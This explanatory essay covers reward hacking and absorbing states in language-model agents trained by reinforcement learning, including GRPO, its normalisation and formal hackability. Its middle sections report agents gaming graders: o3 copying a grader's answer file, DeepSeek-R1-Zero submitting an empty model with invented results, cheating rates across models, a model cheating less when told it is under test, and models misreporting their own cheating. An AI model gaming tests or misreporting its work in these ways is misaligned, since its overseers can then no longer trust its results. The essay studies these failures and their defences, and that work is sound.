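# Reward hacking and absorbing states in language-model agents: how training finds trivially predictable behaviour

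## Background: how a language-model agent is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. The same method can produce agents that do nothing useful. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes training language models of three sizes to do chores in a household simulated in text. The models received the usual reward for finishing a chore, plus a small reward for predicting the next observation. By the end of training, their predictions were always correct, but they finished no chores and every attempt ran to its limit of fifty steps. When Wang replayed one of the models, 93 per cent of its actions repeated the previous action.

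### The agent and its surroundings

A language model takes in text and produces more, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to an environment in a loop. The environment sends an observation, which describes the current situation. The model writes a reply that contains an action, the program passes the action to the environment, and the environment carries it out and sends back the next observation.

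Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) print the prompts they used in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. At each step, the model receives the task, the number of steps taken so far, its two most recent observations and actions, the current observation and a list of permitted actions. It has no other memory of the attempt, so an agent that has opened the same drawer five times in a row sees only the last two openings in its history. It must write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its chosen action between another.

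The experiments repeatedly use two environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned simulated household chores into text games, with 3,553 training tasks of six kinds. *Multi²* (2026) gives the example of cleaning a spatula and putting it on the dining table. The agent types commands such as "go to" and "take", and the game replies "Nothing happens" if a command fails or changes nothing. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent reads an instruction, such as to buy black-and-blue sneakers that can stand rain for under 90 dollars, then searches, clicks through pages and buys one item. Attempts usually stop after 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

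A small model can learn to do well in both WebShop and ALFWorld. In 2022 the best WebShop agent bought a fully suitable product 29 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for expert humans. Zhang and colleagues now report success rates of 81 per cent on WebShop and 96 per cent on ALFWorld, using a model from the open Qwen2.5 family with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Before training, the same model scored 8 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. An agent that ends training with a success rate of zero in these environments has therefore failed to learn, or has lost, something that reinforcement learning can teach.

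### Policies, episodes and rewards

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, whose parameters determine the probability of each next token and therefore of each action. During training the program draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same model in the same kitchen may open the fridge on one attempt and a cupboard on the next.

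Policy entropy measures this variety. For a choice among actions with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log *p*. With natural logarithms, two equally likely actions give 0.69, a 99-to-1 preference gives about 0.06, and a model that always picks the same action gives zero. Entropy can fall because the model has settled on good behaviour or on bad behaviour. An agent that has learned where the fridge is should stop searching for it, and *GAGPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, lists a faster fall in entropy among its signs of stable training.

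One complete attempt at a task is an episode. It ends when the agent succeeds, runs out of steps or, in WebShop, buys something. During the episode the environment gives numerical rewards, and their sum is the return. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common scheme for ALFWorld, which gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action. Apart from that penalty, the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only at the end of the episode, whereas a dense reward comes at every step.

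Sparse reward slows learning. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, point out that an ALFWorld episode can run to more than 20,000 tokens, and a single reward at the end does not show which of its fifty decisions mattered. Dense reward is meant to fix this, but the designer must then choose what to reward at each step, and useful progress is hard to measure directly.

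With either kind of reward, training raises the score, but it improves performance on the task only as far as the score tracks that performance. A score that stands in for the real task is called a proxy reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps of a solution, and rewards for programming rely on tests that cannot cover every case.

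WebShop has the same gap on a small scale. Its reward is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, multiplied by a factor for being the right type of product. Suppose the instruction specifies a colour, a maximum price and two attributes. A product of the right type that meets every condition except the colour earns 0.75, although Yao and colleagues count only a score of 1 as success. The two measures mostly rise together, but not always. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method raised the success rate from 77.0 to 78.1 per cent while the average score fell from 88.8 to 86.8. Those differences are small enough to be noise, but an experimenter who looked only at the score would have picked the other method.

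### Making good actions more likely

Language-model agents mostly learn by policy gradient methods. The program lets the current model make a batch of attempts and scores them. It then gives each sampled action an advantage, a number that is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. Finally it adjusts the parameters so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The direction of the adjustment is the average, over the sampled actions, of

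*A* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, the symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability, and *A* is the advantage. The task enters this formula only through *A*. Any score that yields a positive *A* for pacing up and down will train the agent to pace up and down.

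The formula also gives a larger push to outputs the model already produces often. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt, and show that when the possible outputs share no features, training pushes each one up at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. An output that the model produces half the time and that is slightly better than average, with an advantage of 0.1, gets a push of 0.05. An excellent output with an advantage of 0.9 that appears once in a thousand tries gets a push of 0.0009, less than a fiftieth as much. They prove that in this setting a mediocre but common output can delay progress for an arbitrarily long time.

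Agents often repeat themselves. Shridhar and colleagues noticed in 2020 that an agent without randomness tends to repeat a failed command, because the reply contains nothing new. Feng and colleagues counted how often eight attempts at the same ALFWorld task passed through the same situation. Early in training, more than a fifth of the distinct situations came up ten times or more, which they attributed to invalid actions and loops. Such frequent repeats became rarer as success rose. So agents already loop in the first batch of training, and whether the looping fades depends on the reward.

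Two methods limit how far training moves the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion since the batch was sampled. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's own choices, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference copy's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more.

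At the usual settings, the KL penalty only weakly constrains how far the trained model moves from the starting model. Suppose the starting model picks the first of two words one time in ten, and the trained model picks it nine times in ten. This drastic change gives a divergence of about 1.76. Multiplied by 0.01, the coefficient that both Zhang and colleagues and Wang use, that becomes a penalty of less than 0.02, while typical advantages are around 1. Wang's agents collapsed with the penalty switched on. Some developers omit the penalty, as in *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools and leaves it out to encourage exploration.

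### Comparing attempts at the same task

An advantage needs an expectation to compare with. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to supply it, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average return serves as the expectation:

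advantage = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation

This method is called group normalisation, and DeepSeekMath used it with groups of 64 attempts per question. Agents need many steps for each attempt, so their groups are smaller, with eight attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and four in Wang's.

If one attempt in a group of four at the same ALFWorld task succeeds and three fail, the returns are 10, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2.5. The success is 7.5 above the mean and each failure is 2.5 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 5, gives the success an advantage of +1.5 and each failure −0.5. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared differences by three; dividing by four instead gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists this choice among the things that affect the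 estimate. The advantages would be the same if the reward for success were 1 instead of 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the reward.

Plain GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage. If the successful agent opened six wrong cupboards on its way to the mug, training makes all six openings more likely, and it makes a sensible move in a failed attempt less likely. These errors tend to average out over many groups, but slowly. To correct this, Feng and colleagues add a second comparison, among actions taken from the same situation. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 73 per cent under plain GRPO to about 86 per cent.

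Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare outcomes more weight. A lone success in the group of four gets +1.5, but if there were two successes, each would get +0.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a dispute over this weighting. Some researchers regard the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions as a bias and drop the division, which leaves mean-only normalisation. This weakens the signal from a hard question that the model only occasionally gets right, perhaps the signal most worth having. Feng and colleagues tested their method with and without the division. The two versions scored within a point of each other on ALFWorld, and the version without the division scored 2.4 points higher on WebShop at both model sizes. The choice therefore seems minor as long as the reward measures only the task.

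Now suppose all four attempts fail. Every return is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0 too. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, which avoids division by zero. Each return equals the mean, so all four advantages are 0. When only success is rewarded, a group in which every attempt fails gives no signal about the task, and neither does one in which every attempt succeeds.

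At the start of training, most groups are all-fail groups. Feng and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 4.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks before any reinforcement learning. If every task were equally hard, 85 per cent of groups of four and 72 per cent of groups of eight would contain no success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which pushes both shares higher. Most of the early computation therefore teaches the model nothing about its task, which makes an additional reward for something easier than success attractive. Any such reward that differs between the attempts in an all-fail group gives that group a training signal, and dividing by the standard deviation can scale up even a very small difference to the size of a large one.

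## Reward hacking, and why an optimiser finds it without looking for it

### A definition in terms of two policies

Until 2022, researchers used "reward hacking" loosely for a range of mishaps, such as a simulated racing boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the course. That year Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies by expected return, the average return a policy earns over many episodes. Every policy has one expected return under the proxy reward, *P*, and another under the true reward, *T*, which scores what the designer actually wants. The proxy is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

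*P*(π) < *P*(π′) and *T*(π) > *T*(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1, so the proxy is hackable. Suppose instead that the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. The two rewards never rank any two of the eight possible combinations of rooms in opposite orders, so leaving out the kitchen seems harmless.

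The proxy stops being harmless once the robot's policy can be random, as a language model's is. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Its expected proxy return is 0.9 and its expected true return is 1.9. A policy that always cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. Switching to this second policy raises the expected proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the expected true return by 0.9.

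Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy is hackable. If the agent may choose actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give all of them the same return. This is because expected return is a sum over every action in every situation, where each term is the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy takes it there. If these frequencies are treated as the coordinates of a point, the expected return for each reward increases fastest in one fixed direction. When the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, an agent that can adjust its probabilities can take a small step that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such steps also exist among policies that already score well on the proxy, so considering only those policies does not solve the problem.

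The theorem proves that a bad step exists, but gives no probability that training will take it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because a proxy counts as hackable even if the only conflict involves an excellent policy that the proxy undervalues. Training may never reach such a policy, and they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Almost any practical reward is hackable in this sense, so the label alone cannot distinguish a good proxy from a terrible one, and it matters more which hacks training reaches.

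### How selection finds a hack

Training can find a hack without the model or the designer intending it. Suppose one attempt in twenty contains, by chance, a behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. If the program samples attempts in groups of eight, about a third of the groups will contain at least one such attempt. If one attempt in a group has the behaviour and scores 1 while the other seven score 0, group normalisation gives it an advantage of +2.47 and each of the others −0.35. The update then makes everything in the high-scoring attempt more likely, including the hack.

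The next batch therefore contains the behaviour more often. Once it appears in one attempt in five, 83 per cent of groups include it, and most groups reinforce it. When seven of the eight attempts in a group use it, the remaining attempt gets an advantage of −2.47. When all eight use it, every advantage is zero, and the model has stopped producing the alternatives that might have scored higher. Training cannot distinguish a hack from a solution because it uses only the score.

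OpenAI's models went through several rounds of such a loop. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises the explanation OpenAI published in April 2026. To give ChatGPT more personality, OpenAI had built a reward model (a network that scores replies) meant to favour a "Nerdy" persona. It scored replies that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures higher than similar replies that did not. Training made such mentions more common, and OpenAI then fine-tuned further models on the resulting text, so those models picked up the habit too. Mentioning a goblin does little harm to an answer, so the case is a better example of how training selects a behaviour than of a fall in true return.

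Search methods other than reinforcement learning find hacks too. Skalse and colleagues cite an evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit, which instead produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Rogero describes a case from supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels and receives no reward. In that case, Zech and colleagues trained networks to identify pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

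An optimiser can find reward hacks even if it changes only the model's instructions. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a program called GEPA, which runs a language model with a given set of instructions and shows the transcripts and scores to a second model. The second model proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps them if the average score on the same tasks rises. One test used multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy rewarded the hinted answer when there was a hint and the correct answer otherwise. Across this and two other tests, optimisation generally raised the rate of hacking and lowered the true reward.

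This is weak evidence that prompt optimisation finds hacks by accident. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks with known loopholes, and in the runs behind that result they told the second model to look for hacks. The X-ray networks are a better example, since nobody had pointed them to the shortcut. One practical advantage of prompt optimisation over training is that the hack ends up written in plain words. When another model deleted the hacking instructions, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose.

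### Why the simplest behaviour often comes first

Selection can only strengthen what the model already produces, which favours short behaviours. Suppose a model makes each choice a behaviour requires with probability 0.8. A behaviour requiring two choices appears in 64 per cent of attempts, and one requiring twenty appears in about 1 per cent. The two-step behaviour can be well established before the longer one has appeared often enough to compete.

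A behaviour that works for every input has a further advantage, because training combines the updates from many tasks. Opening the fridge helps when the task involves an egg but wastes a step when it involves a book, so the updates for and against it partly cancel. A trick that earns reward on every task is reinforced by each group. It also succeeds nearly every time the model tries it, whereas a half-learned honest strategy often fails, which lowers its average score even if it would outscore the trick once mastered.

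In an early example from language, in 2017, an agent was supposed to rewrite questions so that a question-answering system could answer them better. Instead, it learned one meaningless rewrite and applied it to every question. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers encourages a similar solution.

A small experiment from 2026 lets us directly compare an easy target with a hard one. The experimenter trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 school mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. The prompt asked the model to solve each problem and put its final answer between two tags. One run rewarded the model for using the tags, regardless of what it put between them. Compliance rose from 0.438 to 0.968 within twenty training steps and reached 1.000 by the end. Accuracy, judged by the last number in the reply, fell from 0.228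 to 0.060 over the same twenty steps and ended at 0.025. The model before training and the model after it are two policies of the kind that Skalse and colleagues define, since the second is better on the proxy and far worse at mathematics.

A second run rewarded the model when the correct answer appeared anywhere in its reply. That score improved much more slowly, from 0.377 to 0.498 over a hundred steps, and use of the tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. In both runs, the ability that earned no reward decayed. A third run combined the two rewards, with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. Compliance rose to 0.838, and accuracy by the last number rose from 0.258 to 0.325. The model learned the easy behaviour first, but it still improved at the hard one when both earned a reward. Each run used a single random seed and a small test set, so the modest gains in accuracy could be noise. The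 collapse in the first run is much larger and persisted through all five later evaluations.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested the same tendency in agents that act over many steps. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid environments, into text. Each environment has an observed reward, which the agent is trained on, and some also have a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn reward without completing laps, by stepping back and forth across a single arrow.

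Before training, Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters scored near the minimum in the environments chosen for training. After training with GRPO, all of them converged on moving back and forth in Boat Race. For the two largest, the observed reward settled at about +22 and the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with roughly +50 for completing laps. The models never sampled the lap-completing policy, so training could not reinforce it.

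Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, mostly in an environment called Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Feng and colleagues' method, which compares actions taken from the same situation, made no difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and showing the agent ten past steps instead of two didn't help. They also tried an entropy bonus across the environments. A coefficient of 0.01 left the shortcuts in place, and 0.1 made the models produce incoherent text. The bonus rewards variety in individual tokens, but to find a lap the agent has to stick with an unusual plan for many steps.

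Another of their environments, Island Navigation, shows that an agent can settle on a poor but easily found policy even when the reward is perfectly accurate. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, and the observed reward is the true reward. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. This ends the episode, and with it the penalty of 1 point per step, so dying quickly scores better than wandering around until time runs out. Since the proxy and the true reward are identical, this cannot be reward hacking under the formal definition.

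Training does not always end this way. In a fourth environment, Distributional Shift, the models improved steadily at every size, and one of the 14-billion-parameter runs on Island Navigation learned to reach the goal. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and found that reinforcement learning elicited hacking less readily than expected. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one coding problem to the next. If so, the result fits the argument about inputs, because an exploit the model has to rediscover for each problem is reinforced much less than one that works everywhere.

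### Elaborate cheating in current agents

Most recent reports of reward hacking describe more sophisticated behaviour than stepping back and forth. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 noticed a file of precomputed answers meant for the grading program and copied them out in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a machine-learning model. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results. Where Thaman could see their reasoning, the models gave an explicit rationale for 72 per cent of the hacks, usually about efficiency.

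Such cheating requires the agent to work out how the grader operates and find an exploit that fits the task, while repeating one action requires neither. Selection by score can strengthen both behaviours, but almost all the evidence on how often elaborate cheating occurs comes from finished models.

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks using files, a command line and Python. An automatic classifier checked the logs for cheating. A run could count as a hack even if its answer was correct, so the measure is broader than the formal definition, which requires true performance to fall. Hacking rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that reinforcement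 learning encourages hacking, but the rest of the two models' later training also differed, so the gap may have another cause.

The rates depended heavily on the environment. When Thaman protected the grader's files and checked intermediate steps, the average hacking rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in task success. Harder versions of the tasks left the same loopholes open but raised the typical length of a successful honest solution from 12 commands to 23, and every model hacked more often. The increase for any one of the low-scoring models was too small to be conclusive, but the pattern across all 13 models supports the idea that models favour shortcuts that are short relative to the honest route.

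The most recent comparison is the reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

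Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less. The figures mainly show a large gap between companies, and some new models still cheat often. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan added in November 2026, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs. The figures do not support a conclusion as broad as "the end of reward hacking", which Cawley raises as a question.

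*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark Fable 5.2 cheats about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although the two tie at 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's test. In one environment, Fable 5.2 normally cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but adding a line to the prompt that called the environment part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls these findings very tentative. If they hold up, a model may cheat less on a recognisable test partly because it recognises the test.

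Instructions and teammates' behaviour also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured.

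Some of the gridworld results have a similar explanation. Çağatan and Zhao also tested four larger models without training them, and deliberately left the goal out of the prompt. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct got a hidden score of −9, while the reasoning version of the same model got 48. When they told the Instruct model to complete laps, its score rose to 22, closing more than half the gap. Ignorance of the task therefore explains much of what looked like hacking, but not all of it, since a gap remained.

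Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which uses coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, also found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for Claude models. SpecBench, another coding benchmark, found the opposite. Every model tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because AISI found that models called their own attempts wrong less than half the time.

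These rates don't measure how often training produces trivial behaviour. For example, an agent that opened the same drawer fifty times would fail every task in Thaman's benchmark, and the classifier would record no cheating.

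## Absorbing states of the environment, of behaviour and of training

An agent that opens the same drawer fifty times can be stuck in three ways. The game may have reached a state where no command has any effect. The agent may be able to do something else but never do it. Or training may have produced this behaviour and be unable to change it. Researchers call all three conditions "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that a random process never leaves once it enters.

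### Three things that can be absorbing

A state of the environment is absorbing if every action taken there leads back to the same state with probability 1, so the definition does not depend on the agent's policy. The usual example is the end of an episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), a paper on imitation learning, follows the common convention that after the last step the agent enters a state that returns to itself whatever the agent does and gives zero reward. One formula can then cover both tasks that end and tasks that go on indefinitely.

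Behaviour is absorbing when, from every state in some set, the policy keeps the agent in that set with probability 1, even though at least one of those states has an action that leads out. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so in practice the condition holds only approximately. For example, an agent that leaves with a probability of 0.001 at each step is still in the set after fifty steps in 95 per cent of episodes.

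In training, the state is the policy, and a region of policies is absorbing if updates that start inside it do not lead back to policies that do the task. The updates may vanish, as they do when all attempts at each task earn the same return, or they may be large and push the policy further into the region. Whether a region is absorbing depends on the training method and on how long training lasts. Suppose a policy succeeds once in a million attempts and each batch contains 128 attempts. The first success will take about 7,800 batches on average, so a run of a few hundred updates will almost certainly end before it. Training the same model to imitate successful examples might get it out of the region quickly. Wang's claim that the collapsed household agents ended in an absorbing state is partly about training, because none of the interventions Wang tried brought them back.

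None of these conditions implies another. When an agent finishes a chore, the environment enters an absorbing state. The agent's behaviour is not absorbing, because the agent has no way out that it fails to take, and the policy learns from such successes. Agents that loop early in training show absorbing behaviour even though the environment would let them leave. Feng and colleagues found that these loops became rarer as success rose, so training was not stuck. A shopping agent, by contrast, might buy a gift card whatever the instruction asks for. If only a fully correct purchase earns a reward, every group is an all-fail group and the policy doesn't change. Training is then stuck, but the agent never loops, since it completes a purchase within a few steps. Training could stall in the same way in an environment where the agent can undo every action and no state is absorbing.

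The conditions can also occur together. Wang's collapsed agents kept repeating themselves even though the game still accepted every other command, and further training did not help. These claims need different evidence. The rules of the game show whether a state has an exit, replaying the episodes shows whether the agent takes it, and only more training shows whether training can recover.

### When a loop pays more than the goal

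Absorbing behaviour can be the best policy under the reward. To see when, it helps to introduce a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now counts for γ^*k* times its face value. If a loop pays *r* at every step and the agent stays in it for ever, the discounted rewards add up to

*r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − γ)

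If the agent instead heads for a goal that pays *R* after *k* steps, and earns nothing on the way, the goal is worth γ^*k* *R*. The loop is therefore the better choice when

*r* / (1 − γ) > γ^*k* *R*

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loop that gives a reward of 0.2 per step has a discounted return of 20, while a goal that gives a reward of 10 and is 20 steps away has a discounted return of about 8.2. The loop would still have the higher return if its reward were only 0.09 per step, less than a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

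An agent that circles forever gets 20, which is more than it can get by circling for a while and then going to the goal. Circling for *n* steps first is worth (1 − γ^*n*) × 20 + γ^*n* × 8.2, a weighted average of the values of the loop and the goal, and the weight on the loop grows with *n*. An agent that leaves after a hundred steps gets 15.7.

A step limit changes the result. In ALFWorld, where the limit is 50 steps and the return is the sum of the rewards, the same loop earns 10, as much as the goal. An agent could collect both rewards by circling for 30 steps and then reaching the goal in the remaining 20, for a total of 16. But it would have to switch at the right moment and then reach the goal without a mistake, which is far harder to learn than circling.

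The best-known loop that earns reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have got by completing the course normally.

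The boat could have steered out of the lagoon at any time, so the environment did not keep it there. Better optimisation would have made the problem worse, because circling in the loop scored more than racing. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing quickly, and they suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the episodes might have prevented this behaviour.

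Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

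Riding in circles can earn more reward than riding to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres and a distant goal, each lap takes the rider about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for distance lost, each lap earns about 60 metres' worth of reward. For a goal one kilometre away, 17 laps earn more of this reward than riding all the way there, and the rider can keep circling after that.

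A loop that earns reward can be very small. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

### Ending too soon, or never ending

By convention, the reward is zero after an episode ends, so adding the same small amount to the reward for every step can change how policies rank. The ranking stays the same in a task that never ends, because every policy gains the same total. But if the task can end, the agent gets the extra amount only while the episode continues. It then has an incentive to prolong the episode if the amount is positive and to end it sooner if the amount is negative.

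Suppose success in a task earns a reward of 10 and takes 20 steps, each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the agent has at most 50 steps but can give up at any time. A successful attempt then scores 8, a failed attempt that runs to the limit scores −5, and giving up on the first step scores −0.1. An agent with a success rate of 8 per cent averages about −4 when it tries, so it does much better by giving up. Trying becomes worthwhile only when the success rate passes 38 per cent, and an agent that always gives up will never reach that rate. The gridworld agents that learned to walk into the water were in this position.

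If each step instead gives a reward of 0.4, the agent receives 18 in total for succeeding after 20 steps and 20 for wandering until the limit, so it does better by leaving the task unfinished. This is true for any reward above one third of a point per step.

An agent can prefer not to end an episode even when waiting earns no reward, if ending is worse. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built a program that played Nintendo games by searching ahead for button presses that raised certain numbers in the game's memory. When it played Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, and just before losing it paused the game and stayed there. If losing on the next step gives a reward of −10, continuing is worth −9.9 and staying paused is worth 0, so pausing is better even though *r* is zero. Pressing the button again would have resumed the game, so the pause was absorbing only in the program's behaviour. No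 training process was stuck, because the program chose its moves by search and did not update a policy as it played.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the same bias in adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods not designed to reward survival. In these methods, a second network, called a discriminator, estimates the probability, *D*, that each step came from an expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward rises with *D*. Two common formulas for it are −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative, and log *D*, which is never positive.

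They illustrate the first formula with an environment of two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A slower agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's steps and the agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it a *D* of 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its *D* is 2/3. The step from 2 back to 1 never appears in the expert's behaviour, so it earns no reward.

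With logarithms to base 10, the rewards for the two useful steps are about 0.30 and 0.48. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the dawdling route 1.06. The agent scores better than the expert it is supposed to copy because it is rewarded twice for the same approach, and the wasted step barely lowers its return. The expert's route would score higher only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last.

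The formula that is never positive has the opposite effect and pushes agents to end episodes early in tasks where they should stay alive. A third formula can take either sign but has the same problem at the start of training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert. Most steps then earn negative rewards, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

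These biases can also make a method look better than it is. A reward that is always positive suits tasks that mostly require survival, such as keeping a simulated robot upright, so the agent may do well even if the discriminator has learned little. Kostrikov and colleagues address the biases by dropping the assumption that the end of the episode is worth zero. Their discriminator also evaluates the absorbing state, and the agent receives a learned reward for being there. If the expert finishes quickly, the agent can then learn to do the same. A later workshop paper, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), argues that existing reward functions also fail in tasks with several possible endings, and proposes a new reward function for those tasks.

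### A bonus that no loop can collect

Adding rewards along the way to help an agent find a distant goal is called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add such rewards without that risk. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from *s* to the next state *s*′, it receives the bonus

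*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

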